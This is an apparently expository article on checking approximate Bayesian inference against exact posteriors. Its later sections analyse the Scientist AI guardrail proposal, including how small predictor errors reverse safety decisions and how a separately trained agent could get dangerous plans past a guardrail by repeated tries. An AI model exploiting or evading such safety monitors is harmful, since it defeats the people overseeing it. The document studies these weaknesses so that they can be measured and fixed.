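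The most realistic test used a spatial model of HIV prevalence in Kenya and a fast approximation called INLA. The histogram from 1,000 simulations looked acceptable, but a plot of the cumulative distribution showed a slight bias. Talts and colleagues still consider INLA a good approximation for a country with a prevalence of around 5%, but they think it would be inappropriate at 0.1%, where most samples would contain no cases. A result for one prior therefore may not hold for another, even with the same model and algorithm.

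The test needs many simulations to detect small errors. With 1,000 simulations and ten bins, an exact system has between about 76 and 124 ranks in any given bin 99% of the time. A system whose standard deviation is 10% too small would average 124 in each outer bin, so this error is on the borderline of detection. The error is only 0.012 nats in KL divergence. On a conjugate model, comparing the system's standard deviation with the exact one would reveal the error on the first dataset.

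Each simulation requires a complete run of the system, which can be expensive for MCMC but is cheap for amortised inference.

### A system that ignores the data

A system that always returns the prior passes this test if the ranks are computed from the parameters alone. Its L draws and θ all come from the prior, so θ is again equally likely to take any position among them. In the burglary example, such a system answers 0.1 whether or not the alarm sounds. Because there is a burglary on 10% of all nights, this answer is calibrated but wrong, as was the constant answer of 0.5 discussed earlier.

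A system that computes the exact posterior from only half of the observations also passes. More generally, as Dax and colleagues point out, errors on different datasets can cancel out in the histogram.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, showed that this limitation, which several earlier papers treated as inherent to the method, can be avoided by ranking a test quantity f(θ, y) that depends on both the parameter and the data. They most recommend the joint likelihood p(y | θ) of all the data. If the system is exact, the ranks of any such quantity are still uniform. They also break ties at random, which extends the method to discrete unknowns such as "burglary or no burglary".

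Comparing likelihoods reveals when a system returns the prior, because the parameter that generated the data usually fits them better than a random draw from the prior does. In the model with prior N(0, 1) and noise variance 1, the generating parameter has the higher likelihood 70% of the time, compared with 50% against a draw from the exact posterior.

Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two correlated parameters, whose exact posterior has a closed form. They built systems with deliberate errors and checked which quantities revealed the errors. When they ranked only the two parameters, every system in the table passed.

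| Error in the system | Result when ranking the joint likelihood |
|---|---|
| Returns the prior | Large discrepancy after a handful of simulations |
| Ignores one of 3 observations | Reliable detection after about 20 simulations |
| Ignores one of 20 observations | Only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations |
| Treats the two unknowns as independent | Quick detection, ahead of all other quantities |
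| Opposite errors on datasets with positive and negative averages | Detection only after many simulations |

Ranking only the likelihood of the ignored observation revealed the third error much faster. Sums, differences or products of two unknowns also reveal the fourth error, the one that correct marginals hid in the alarm network. Test quantities like these could have helped distinguish the two versions of JSP-GFN, only one of which could represent correlated weights.

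Modrák and colleagues prove that one test quantity, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the system's density, can detect any wrong posterior. But computing this ratio requires the exact posterior, so evaluators have to guess which other quantities will work.

The likelihood is not always a good choice of quantity to test. In a case taken from a user forum, an exponent in a formula was off by one, which slightly biased the results. Tests of the first parameter and the prior density revealed the mistake fairly quickly, while tests of the likelihood took much longer. Testing more quantities also produces more false alarms unless the evaluator corrects for the number of tests, which reduces the power to detect errors.

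Modrák and colleagues offer anecdotal evidence that checking a few well-chosen quantities catches most bugs: they found it hard to think of plausible programming mistakes that such checks would miss. This is less reassuring for neural networks, which can learn a rule that works on common datasets and fails on rare ones. Suppose a system is exact except on one simulated dataset in 1,000, where all its draws are far too high, so θ has rank 0. The share of ranks in the lowest tenth rises from 10% to 10.09%. Detecting that difference would take about a million simulations.

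### Annealing in both directions

Bidirectional Monte Carlo uses the exact draw in a different way, to put an upper limit on a sampler's error. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, apply it to annealed importance sampling, a method that moves gradually from the prior to the posterior through the distributions

p(θ) p(y | θ)^β, with β rising from 0 to 1.

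When β is 0 this is the prior, and when β is 1 it is the posterior before normalisation. At low β the peaks are less pronounced, so the sampler can cross between them more easily. A run has three steps:

1. Draw θ from the prior and set a weight to 1.
2. Increase β slightly, multiply the weight by p(y | θ) raised to the power of the increase, and move θ with an MCMC step designed for the new distribution. Repeat until β reaches 1.
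3. Take the final θ as an approximate posterior draw and the weight as an estimate of p(y), the denominator in Bayes' rule.

The denominator p(y) is also called the marginal likelihood. The weight equals p(y) on average over runs, but this average may depend on rare runs with very large weights, while nearly all other runs have weights below p(y). The logarithm of the weight therefore underestimates log p(y) on average. The probability that it overestimates log p(y) by more than b nats is below e^(−b), which is 0.7% for 5 nats.

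The reverse run starts from an exact posterior draw and lowers β from 1 to 0. Its weight estimates 1/p(y), so the logarithm of the inverse weight overestimates log p(y) on average. The two runs together bracket the true value. Nobody has an exact posterior draw for real data, but for simulated data the θ that generated y is one.

The distance between the two estimates also limits the error of the sampler's draws. Let p be the exact posterior and q the distribution of the final draws from the forward run. Grosse and colleagues show that

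average forward estimate ≤ log p(y) − KL(q‖p),

average reverse estimate ≥ log p(y) + KL(p‖q).

Subtracting the first line from the second removes the unknown log p(y), so the average gap is at least KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), the Jeffreys divergence. This divergence is large if the sampler misses probable hypotheses or returns improbable ones. The gap can be larger than the divergence because it includes differences along the entire forward and reverse paths, not only at the posterior end.

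Suppose a window is broken in the burglary example, and the annealing consists of a single jump from β = 0 to β = 1 with no MCMC step. The forward run draws from the prior and uses the likelihood as its weight, so its average estimate of the log marginal likelihood is 0.1 × log 0.8 + 0.9 × log 0.1 = −2.09. The reverse run starts from the exact posterior, in which a burglary has probability 0.47, so its average estimate is −1.32. The true value, log 0.17 = −1.77, lies between the two. The gap of 0.77 nats equals the Jeffreys divergence between the prior and the posterior, because there are no intermediate steps to widen it. A sampler that returned the prior would produce a clear gap here, although it passes simulation-based calibration on the parameters.

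The limit holds only on average. In this example, a single pair of runs gives a gap of zero 52% of the time and a negative gap 5% of the time. The evaluator can repeat the runs, but each simulated dataset has only one exact draw, so all its reverse runs must start from the same point. Longer annealing makes the starting point matter less, and averaging over many simulated datasets removes the problem.

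### Testing the limit on solvable problems

The Jeffreys divergence could in principle be so much smaller than the gap that the gap would be useless as an upper limit. To check this, Grosse and colleagues computed both quantities exactly for three distributions on a grid of 49 points. Two were random, one with mild differences in probability between points and one with extreme differences. The third had four regions separated by a barrier of very improbable points. The table gives the results in nats.

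| Distribution | Divergence, 100 annealing distributions | Divergence, 1,000 annealing distributions | Average gap, 1,000 annealing distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild random | 0.13 | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| Extreme random | 4.73 | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| Four regions | 1.65 | 1.09 | 1.18 |

For the mild distribution, the gap is about 14 times the true divergence, but both are small enough to show that the sampler works well. For the two difficult distributions, the gap exceeds the true divergence by only 26% and 9%. Here the solvable problems validate a check for use on unsolvable ones, but three small examples don't show how tight the limit is in large models.

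Grosse and colleagues then added the method to Stan and WebPPL, two probabilistic programming languages in which a user writes a model as a program and the software does the inference. They used a model that approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller matrices. The user can keep both matrices in the program or remove one by integrating over it exactly. In Stan, removing one matrix reduced the number of steps needed but slowed each step so much that keeping both was faster overall. In WebPPL, removing one made inference far faster. Users could not easily have predicted this difference, and the usual convergence diagnostics do not measure it directly.

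Grosse and colleagues judged the WebPPL runs against a value of log p(y) from Stan, where the two estimates were within 1 nat of each other. A gap of 1 nat is small enough for comparing running times but is not close agreement with the posterior. Two normal distributions with the same variance and means one standard deviation apart have a Jeffreys divergence of 1 nat and a total variation distance of 0.38.

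The method also revealed a bug in WebPPL. In one model, the reverse estimates were well below the forward ones, which is very unlikely in theory. WebPPL's code for drawing from a multivariate normal distribution had a mistake, so the "exact" draws at the start of the reverse runs were wrong.

Grosse and colleagues' method applies directly only to annealed importance sampling and similar algorithms, so it can't test a transformer that outputs probabilities. But for any system that states an explicit distribution q(θ | y), the evaluator can compute

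log [p(θ) p(y | θ) / q(θ | y)]

at the exact draw and at draws from the system. The average difference between the two is exactly the Jeffreys divergence, since log p(y) cancels. Modrák and colleagues mention a 2021 proposal by Justin Domke to estimate this divergence over many simulated datasets. An evaluator can thus measure a network's average distance from posteriors that nobody can compute.

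This requires a formula for the joint probability of the data and everything in the system's answer. For a network of diseases and findings, the formula exists if the system gives a probability to each complete set of diseases. If it gives only the probability of one disease, the evaluator must sum over all the others, which is intractable.

### Whether simulated data resemble the real data

Both methods test a system on data that the model generates, which may be much easier than users' data. In the medical network QMR-DT, for example, if each of the roughly 600 diseases had a prior of 0.001, simulated patients would have 0.6 diseases on average, and 55% would have none. The real cases generally involved several diseases, so belief propagation might have done well on most simulated patients even though it failed on four real cases.

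One remedy is to select among the simulated datasets. An exact system has uniform ranks on any subset selected using only the data. With the same priors, about one simulated patient in 300 has four or more diseases. An evaluator could therefore simulate many patients with little computation and test the system only on those with as many positive findings as the real cases. Selecting patients by their diseases would invalidate the test, because the diseases would no longer be exact draws from the posterior given the findings.

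Grosse and colleagues propose a different protocol, called BREAD, for models with hyperparameters, which are general settings such as the noise variance. Statisticians often give these very broad priors, so data simulated from the full prior can look nothing like the real data. The protocol has four steps:

1. Estimate the hyperparameters from the real dataset with approximate inference.
2. Fix them at those estimates, draw the other parameters from the prior and simulate a dataset.
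3. Run the annealing in both directions on the simulated dataset.
4. Run the forward annealing on the real dataset too, with different numbers of steps, and check that its estimates level off at a similar rate on both datasets.

When the hyperparameters are fixed, the reverse run no longer starts from an exact draw. Grosse and colleagues therefore first run some MCMC steps to bring the starting point closer to the posterior. In a regression model, the results were indistinguishable after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps, which suggests that a few are enough. This is weaker evidence for models that are hard to sample, because a sampler that barely moves would also give the same results after any number of steps.

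In another regression model in Stan, the curves for a real health dataset and a simulated one levelled off at about the same rate. Grosse and colleagues call this comparison a heuristic and would prefer a stronger one. Its main weakness is that a forward run can level off at the wrong value. If the sampler never finds a second group of probable parameters for the real data, its estimates still stabilize, and no reverse run is available on the real data to reveal the omission. The first step also relies on approximate inference on the real data, so an error there could make the simulated data misleading.

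### Comparing a few candidates

Even when nobody can compute the posterior probability of a hypothesis, the relative probability of two hypotheses is often easy to compute. It is the ratio of their prior times likelihood, because the normalizing constant cancels. An evaluator can therefore restrict a hard problem to two hypotheses and check whether a system gives them the right relative probabilities.

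Chakraborty and Meel (2019), in *On Testing of Uniform Samplers*, developed a test of this kind, called Barbarik, for programs that are supposed to draw solutions of a Boolean formula uniformly at random. The uniform distribution over solutions is a Bayesian posterior if all assignments are equally probable beforehand and the evidence is that the formula is true. If the formula has 2^60 solutions, a tester could draw a million samples and never see the same one twice, so counting how often each solution appears is not a practical way to check uniformity.

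Barbarik works as follows:

1. Draw one solution from the program under test and another from a trusted uniform sampler.
2. Write a new formula that allows only these two solutions. Extra variables give the new formula many solutions in total, half of them for each candidate.
3. Run the program on the new formula repeatedly and count how often each candidate appears.
4. Reject the program if the split is too far from half and half. Otherwise, repeat with new pairs.

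Drawing the candidates from different samplers makes errors easier to find. Suppose a program gives half of the solutions nine times the probability of the other half. A candidate drawn from the program is in the favoured half with probability 0.9, and a candidate drawn uniformly is in the other half with probability 0.5. So in 45% of pairs, the program should return its own candidate nine times as often as the uniform one. A few dozen runs would reveal this, however many solutions the original formula has.

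With high probability, Barbarik accepts a program whose distribution is within a tolerance ε of uniform and, under an additional assumption, rejects one whose total variation distance from uniform is more than η. It uses on the order of 1/(η − ε)⁴ samples, regardless of the number of variables. In the experiments, it accepted the sampler UniGen and rejected the samplers QuickSampler and STS.

The additional assumption is that the program treats the two candidates in the restricted problem as it does in the original one. A program could be badly biased on large formulas and still pass if it sampled correctly from two-candidate formulas. *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) cites the rejection of several samplers as evidence for the assumption, but the rejections show only that those samplers were also biased on the restricted formulas. They are not evidence that an accepted sampler behaves the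 same way on the restricted and original formulas. The assumption matters less for UniGen, which has a separate theoretical guarantee.

The assumption would be doubtful for language models. Asking a model to choose between two hypotheses in a new conversation changes the context, and Filbry and colleagues found that models often gave contradictory answers across conversations. A model that weighs two hypotheses correctly when asked about them alone may not do so when they are among a thousand.

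Barbarik also needs a trusted uniform sampler, and *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (2025) reports that Barbarik's results are unreliable if that sampler isn't uniform. On simulated data, a Bayesian evaluator can avoid this problem because the parameter that generated the data is an exact draw from the posterior. But posteriors are rarely uniform, so the test must allow for unequal probabilities. A successor called Barbarik2 did this but needed too many samples for large problems. *On Scalable Testing of Samplers* (2023) presents a version that needs exponentially fewer.

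### Random subsets for generative flow networks

Restricting the comparison is simpler for generative flow networks, which build graphs step by step, because an evaluator can calculate or estimate the probability that the trained network gives to any particular graph. The network never has to solve a restricted problem, so the evaluator doesn't need to assume that it behaves consistently.

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a measure based on this idea. They take a small random set of graphs, rescale the network's probabilities to sum to 1 within the set, and do the same with the rewards. They then compute the total variation distance between the two and average it over many sets. In their experiments, this measure was a better guide to correctness than the popular alternatives.

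Comparing rescaled probabilities within a set of graphs can expose errors that edge probabilities hide. For example, the earlier system returned only the empty graph and the graph with both edges. For a set containing the empty graph and a graph with one edge, its rescaled probabilities are 1 and 0, while the correct ones are 1/2 and 1/2.

Choosing the sets becomes difficult in larger problems. Two graphs picked uniformly at random from the 4 × 10^18 graphs on ten variables are both likely to have almost no posterior probability, so a correct ratio between them matters little. Picking from the graphs that the network returns excludes any graphs that it misses. The JSP-GFN paper's comparison of log-probabilities with log-rewards has this weakness. On simulated data, the evaluator can add the graph that generated the data, provided the simulation used the same prior as the inference. A network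 that misses part of the posterior would then sometimes give that graph almost no probability.

Better training cannot remove all such errors. da Silva and colleagues show that the graph neural networks inside many of these systems limit which distributions the systems can represent. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024), an earlier version of the work, proves that a suitably designed system can learn any distribution over trees, and gives simple cases with other graphs where the balance condition cannot be met. Accurate results on trees would therefore not guarantee that the same kind of system could learn a posterior over other graphs.

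### What a pass certifies

| Check | What a pass certifies | An error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | The chosen quantities have the right ranks on average over simulated datasets | Wrong answers on rare datasets, or errors that cancel |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo | The divergence for a simulated dataset is below a limit, on average over runs | Failure on real data unlike the simulated data |
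| Restriction to a few candidates | The relative probabilities within the chosen sets are right | Missing probability outside those sets |

No exact posterior draw is available for the real observation, and Dax and colleagues describe two checks that don't need one. A posterior predictive check draws parameters from the system's posterior, simulates new data from them and tests whether the real observation looks typical of the results. It can reveal a model that doesn't fit reality, which the other checks can't do, but it is a weak test of inference. With a prior of N(0, 1) and noise variance 1, an observation of 2.1 is only 1.5 standard deviations from the mean of data simulated from the prior, so even a system that ignored the observation and returned the prior would pass.

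The second check requires a likelihood the evaluator can calculate. Each of the system's draws gets a weight equal to its prior times its likelihood, divided by the probability density the system assigned to it. If the system is exact, all the weights are equal. Very uneven weights reveal an error, and Dax and colleagues regard nearly equal weights as some of the strongest evidence available that the system is accurate.

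The weights can be nearly equal even when a system misses part of the posterior entirely. In Feng and Huan's example with two equally probable groups of θ values, a system that returned only one group, in the right proportions, would have equal weights and a total variation distance of 0.5 from the exact posterior. Dax and colleagues consider this unlikely for networks trained on the forward KL divergence, which heavily penalises missing hypotheses. They accept that it can happen on data unlike the training data, but expect the rest of the posterior to be visibly wrong as well. This is a plausible claim about how networks usually fail, but it cannot be confirmed from the weights.

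## The Scientist AI proposal and the error of its predictor

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system whose answers would approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements about the whole world. Nobody can compute that posterior, so the proposal depends heavily on how close the approximation is and on what happens when it isn't close enough. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, proposed the design with colleagues in 2025. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) then gave a formal argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Many of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director.

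### The predictor and its guardrail

The central component is a predictor, Q, which takes a statement y and a context x and outputs the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which Q might output 0.05. Q's target is P_n(y | x), the exact posterior after updating a broad prior over causal models on a dataset of n records. Most text enters the dataset only as a record that somebody made a claim. The truth of the claim is an unobserved variable, and Q has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data.

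Q can answer directly, in one pass through a neural network, or by averaging over explanations. For the second method, another network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might be relevant to the question. The system samples truth values for these statements from Q, gets Q's answer under each sample, and averages the answers. This can improve accuracy, but a small sample will often miss a rare possibility. If a harm happens only when some unobserved statement is true, and that statement has probability 0.02, then there is a 55% chance that none of 30 samples will include it, and the estimated probability of harm will be zero.

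A guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses Q to estimate the probability of a harm chosen by the designers, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. Q puts the chance of success at 55%, but it also gives a 30% chance that releasing this number would cause harm, so the system returns no prediction. The formal rule compares log-odds. The system withholds the answer if

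log [h₁/(1 − h₁)] − log [h₀/(1 − h₀)] ≥ α,

where h₁ and h₀ are the predicted probabilities of harm with and without the release, and α is a threshold that people choose.

### Accuracy with unlimited and limited computation

Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is zero only when Q equals P_n. Like log loss, this objective determines the best possible answer but not how close training gets to it. They therefore assume that, as training continues, Q comes within a shrinking distance δ of P_n on all but a vanishing share of the questions that arise in deployment. This assumption is compatible with the hardness theorems because it sets no limit on the computation required. For some classes of question, that computation could grow exponentially with problem size.

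They derive a property called epistemic caution from this assumption. For a small number ρ, Q fails on a question if it answers below ρ/2 when the exact probability is above ρ, or above 1 − ρ/2 when the exact probability is below 1 − ρ. Every failure is therefore an error of more than ρ/2. Errors that large become vanishingly rare by assumption, so failures do too. The proof is valid, but its conclusion adds little to the assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that Q may be overconfident on rare questions after any finite amount of training.

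The summary of Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* makes a stronger claim, that people can trust such a system whenever it expresses high confidence. The definition of caution also leaves out some errors that matter. Whatever the value of ρ, a low answer counts as a failure only if the exact probability is more than twice that answer. If the exact probability of harm is 0.015 and Q answers 0.008, Q has not failed, even though a cutoff of 0.01 lies between the two numbers.

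To allow for the error that comes with finite computation, Bengio and colleagues propose safety margins. If Q is within δ of P_n, a user who needs the exact probability to be below 0.1 can require an answer below 0.1 − δ. They also propose that the system abstain when the uncertainty is large. Both measures need an estimate of the error, but the paper leaves quantifying computational uncertainty to future work. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with an interview podcast, that he has a recipe for training the system to estimate its own error, though the formal safety guarantee doesn't depend on it.

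### Entropy as a sign of missing computation

Q's entropy might provide such an estimate. Given the data, the exact posterior probability of a statement is a fixed number, but Q may not have done enough computation to find it. According to Bengio and colleagues, Q's entropy quantifies the resulting uncertainty.

This remark needs qualification for ordinary questions. If Q gives rain a probability of 0.5, the entropy of its answer is 1 bit, whether the exact posterior is 0.5 or is 0.99 and too hard for Q to compute. The remark makes more sense for questions about the posterior itself, such as "Is the posterior probability of rain below 0.3?", which the paper treats as statements in their own right. The correct answer is yes or no, so any entropy in Q's answer comes from insufficient computation. But low entropy doesn't prove that the computation was sufficient, because Q could assign a high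 probability to the wrong answer.

There is some reason to expect the extra entropy to be informative. If training minimises log loss and Q can't distinguish between the questions in a group, its best single answer is the average of their exact answers. For the earlier system that answered 0.5 when the exact posteriors were 0.9 and 0.1, the extra entropy was 0.531 bits, the same as its average KL divergence. The two are equal for any calibrated predictor of yes-or-no questions. For an overconfident one, the divergence is larger.

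An evaluator could check this on the logic networks used to prove the hardness theorems. In these networks, a coin's posterior is 0 or nearly 1, depending on whether a formula has a solution. With 20 variables, a computer can try all 1,048,576 assignments, but a neural network probably can't solve the hard cases in one pass. The context x must describe the whole network, including its probabilities. Otherwise nobody would know the exact answer even to a small question, because P_n depends on a prior over every causal model. The table shows the entropy that a well-behaved Q should have.

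| Exact posterior | Easy computation | Hard computation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 or 1 | Near 0 bits | Up to 1 bit, falling as Q gets more computation |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit, with any amount of computation |

The informative test case is a posterior that is sharp but hard to compute, because only there should a lack of computation raise Q's entropy. If half of the hard formulas have solutions and Q can't distinguish them from the rest, it should assign each formula a 0.5 probability of having a solution. If it instead assigns 0.97 or 0.03 and is on the wrong side of 0.5 half of the time, its entropy is 0.19 bits, while its average KL divergence from the exact posterior is 2.55 bits.

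Loopy belief propagation was overconfident in this way in the example with two rare diseases, and so was Gemini 2.5 Pro when told not to simulate. Neither was trained as Q would be, but both produced distributions with less entropy than the reference posterior.

### A small error that reverses the decision

A guardrail can fail even when the average error looks excellent. As a simplification of the paper's rule, suppose the system releases an answer whenever the predicted probability of harm is below 0.01. The exact probability is 0.02, so the system should withhold the answer, but Q predicts 0.008 and the system releases it. The KL divergence is only

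0.02 × ln(0.02/0.008) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.992) = 0.0183 − 0.0119 = 0.0064 nats.

If the exact probability were 0.3 and Q predicted 0.5, the divergence would be 0.082 nats, nearly 13 times as large, yet the system would correctly withhold the answer.

Averaging makes the error even harder to see. If Q makes this error on 10 questions in a test family of 1,000 and is exact on the other 990, the average KL divergence is 0.000064 nats, lower than either average that Agarwal and colleagues reported for their transformers. If those 10 were the only questions the guardrail should have blocked, it would have missed all of them. Q's entropy doesn't reveal the error either, because on each of the 10 it is only 0.067 bits, less than half the exact posterior's 0.141.

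Lowering the cutoff by a margin could prevent the mistake. A margin in probability would have to be at least 0.012, the size of the error, but subtracting that from the cutoff of 0.01 gives a negative number, so the system would never release anything. A margin in log-odds works better. The error on that scale is 0.93, and lowering the cutoff by that much gives a probability of about 0.004. The system would then withhold this answer but still release those with a predicted risk below the new cutoff. However, the paper's convergence assumption and margins use differences in probability, which can be tiny for rare harms even when the log-odds are badly wrong.

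The same error can make the paper's actual rule give the wrong decision. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.005 if the system withholds the answer, and α is 1. Releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm by 1.40 under the exact posterior but by only 0.47 under Q's prediction, which is below α, so the system releases it. The system would also release the answer if Q correctly predicted a 0.02 probability of harm from releasing it but overestimated the probability of harm from withholding it as 0.0125 instead of 0.005. Overestimating harm can therefore make the system less cautious. An evaluator with exact posteriors should count how often Q's predictions reverse the guardrail's decision, and count wrong releases separately from wrong refusals.

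Even a guardrail that used the exact posterior could let risk build up over many answers. If 100 released answers each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.1, and the increases added up, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the total risk under the exact posterior stays acceptable.

An older proposal is less sensitive to errors in the posterior. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) finds the theory of the world with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm, and uses that theory's prediction instead of an average over theories. Suppose one theory gives harm a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.95, and the second has an exact posterior of 0.02. The average is 0.020. If Q gives the second theory only 0.0074, the average falls to 0.008 and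 the answer passes the cutoff. But the second theory still has the larger product, 0.0070 against 0.0010, so the cautious rule uses 0.95 and blocks the answer.

This rule also blocks many answers whose average risk is acceptable. For independent observations, the chosen prediction is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true theory's after enough data, provided that the posteriors are exact and the prior gives the true theory some probability. The paper lists imperfect estimation as an open problem.

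### Mistakes with a common cause

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues also proved a safety theorem that does not require Q to be accurate. It bounds the probability that training produces a "dangerous" predictor, one whose answers would together raise the risk of harm above a set limit even with the guardrail in place. The theorem does not cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes.

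The bound is small only if dangerous predictors are rare among those with a similar training loss and training does not favour the dangerous ones. The paper argues that they are rare because serious harm requires many wrong safety judgements that fit together. Its example is a chatbot that could cause severe harm only if the guardrail misjudged 10,000 separate messages. If 1% of predictors misjudged any given message, and the errors were independent, the share of predictors that misjudged all of them would be 10^(−20,000).

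But approximation errors often have a common cause. If a predictor underestimates one kind of harm because its averages miss rare explanations, it may do so in all 10,000 cases. The relevant probability is then the probability of that single flaw, which could be 1%. Bengio and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and they argue that even ordinary approximation errors would need to fall into a rare pattern to sustain serious harm. Their argument is plausible for harms that require an elaborate plan, but less convincing for harms that one systematic underestimate would be enough to allow.

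The Scientist AI proposal suggests searching for dangerous predictors among those with a similar loss. This search could refute the claim that they are rare if it found many, but it could not prove the claim. Problems with exact answers would allow a more direct measurement, because an evaluator could train several predictors, compute their errors on many related questions about harm, and see whether the errors tend to occur together.

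### Published tests and outside criticism

No published comparison between a Scientist AI predictor and exact posteriors was found. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and LawZero describes the experiments as proposals. The paper cites Deleu and colleagues' work on generative flow networks as an early implementation of training towards a posterior. Deleu and colleagues compared their results with exact posteriors on graphs of five variables. Q could be tested on ProteinWorld, which comes from an outside group, Filbry and colleagues, because the ProteinWorld prompts state the prior and likelihoods.

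Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, writes in his summary of the episode that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. Bengio and colleagues raise the most relevant objection themselves: exact inference is usually intractable and data are finite, so an approximation may be untrustworthy. They reply that asymptotic guarantees are standard in learning theory, that the Explainer reduces the error, and that margins and abstention can handle the rest. They add that approximation errors don't reward the system for steering the world. This last reply addresses the worry about hidden goals, but not the worry that a guardrail will let harm through by mistake. Margins can address that second worry only if someone can estimate the error.

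The error also matters more when another AI system chooses the questions. Bengio accepted in the interview with 80,000 Hours that "neural nets are never going to be perfect" and that a separately trained agent might learn to exploit a guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail passes one in every 1,000 dangerous plans, an agent that tries 1,000 independent dangerous plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio's answer is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network, and to keep the agent from optimising where the guardrail is uncertain, which again requires the system to detect its own errors.

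Wiblin also raised the worry that a system limited to prediction would learn less than one that can run experiments. Bengio replied that such a system could learn from records of other agents' actions, and that an agent built on the predictor could choose informative experiments. Measuring Q's distance from P_n would not settle this dispute, which is about how much P_n can reveal about the world.

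Bengio expects the first versions to be "scrappy" systems that probably won't meet the conditions the mathematics requires, though he thinks they would still be useful as guardrails. He also said that fine-tuning an existing model, which costs less than training one from scratch, would lose the guarantees. Researchers would therefore have to measure how accurate these early systems are. The planned experiments are meant to show more honesty and less deception, including in small models with fewer than about ten billion weights. It would be inexpensive to test models this small on thousands of problems with exact posteriors.

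## Whether agreement on tractable cases carries over to intractable ones

Evaluators cannot directly check whether agreement on solvable problems carries over to an intractable query, because they would need the exact posterior, which nobody has. Anyone who relies on a system like the Scientist AI's predictor therefore needs an argument that the agreement carries over. Part of the evidence can come from how the error changes as problems approach the limit of what evaluators can solve.

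### What happened at the edge of the solvable range

The table collects the main cases. The last column gives the result on the hardest or least familiar problems in each study.

| System and problem family | Source of the reference | Result on the easier problems | What varied | Result at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief propagation, Bayesian networks (Murphy and colleagues) | Junction tree, QUICKSCORE | Close correlation with exact marginals | Network, disease priors | No convergence on four medical cases |
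| Graph network, Gaussian models (Fei and Pitkow) | Matrix inversion | About 1/30 of belief propagation's squared error at 10 variables | Number of variables | No advantage in the tests above 30 variables |
| Learned elimination, random couplings (Cheng and colleagues) | Probably sampling | 0.011 per variable at 100 variables | Size and coupling strength together | 0.080 at 1,000 variables |
| Generative flow network, graphs as hypotheses | Enumeration | 0.00002 nats at four variables | Number of variables | 0.0005 nats at five, with no exact test at six |
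| Variational network, linear models (Feng and Huan) | Closed form | 0.69 nats at 5 unknowns | Number of unknowns | 8.16 nats at 20 unknowns |
| Transformer, hidden states (Agarwal and colleagues) | Forward algorithm | 0.000075 bits at 20 symbols | Sequence length | 0.029 bits at 50 symbols |
| Transformer, matchings (Dalal and colleagues) | Enumeration | 0.008 bits on rotations | Kind of matching | 1.12 bits on ax + b |
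| Language models, ProteinWorld (Filbry and colleagues) | Closed form, then simulation | Close to 0 nats with reasoning | Form of the likelihood | 1.07 nats in one example without Python, 0.001 with it |

The rows use different measures, so errors can be compared only within a row. Even within the ProteinWorld row, the comparison is rough, because Filbry and colleagues ran different models on the simple and hard versions.

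Performance was worse at the edge in every row, but sometimes still good. An error of 0.029 bits on sequences 2.5 times the training length would be acceptable for many purposes. Some of the worst failures followed a change in the disease priors, the kind of matching or the form of the likelihood, and had little to do with size.

### The argument for transfer

The case for trusting a system on intractable queries needs four premises:

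1. **Agreement.** The system's answers match the exact posteriors on a tractable family.
2. **Generality.** It gets those answers by a general procedure, one that doesn't depend on whatever makes the family tractable.
3. **Continuity.** It uses the same procedure on harder queries.
4. **Sufficiency.** It has enough computation for that procedure to give accurate answers there.

If all four are true, the answers to the harder queries are accurate too. A test on solvable problems directly supports only agreement. If a system makes no large error on 1,000 random problems from a family, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it makes large errors on fewer than 0.3% of such problems. That figure applies only to problems drawn in the same way, and the problems with large errors could still include every question on which a guardrail has to act.

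### Shortcuts that work only on solvable problems

A system can rely on the same feature that makes a family of problems tractable. Belief propagation is the clearest example, because it is exact on networks without loops, however many variables they have. An evaluator who used only such networks would never find a mistake, but on the small burglary network with two neighbours, which has a loop, belief propagation gives 0.42 instead of 0.36.

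The feature can also be a short sufficient statistic, a summary of the data that contains everything relevant to the posterior. In the elimination task, this summary is the set of outputs already used. The LSTM did well there but failed on hidden states, where the summary has to change with the state. Agarwal and colleagues accordingly limit their claim to filtering and elimination, and do not extend it to choosing between kinds of model in general. Dalal and colleagues later tested choosing between kinds of model and found large errors.

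Testing on problems with a closed formula can mislead in the same way. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and they read 0 and 10. With a flat prior, the posterior is normal with mean 5 and variance 0.5, and the variance would be the same if both instruments had read 5. A network could learn to average the readings and ignore their disagreement, and it would be exact on every problem of this kind. If the noise is instead Cauchy with scale 1, which often produces extreme errors, the posterior density at 5 is less than a sixth of the density at either reading, so the network's answer is centred on a value that is probably wrong.

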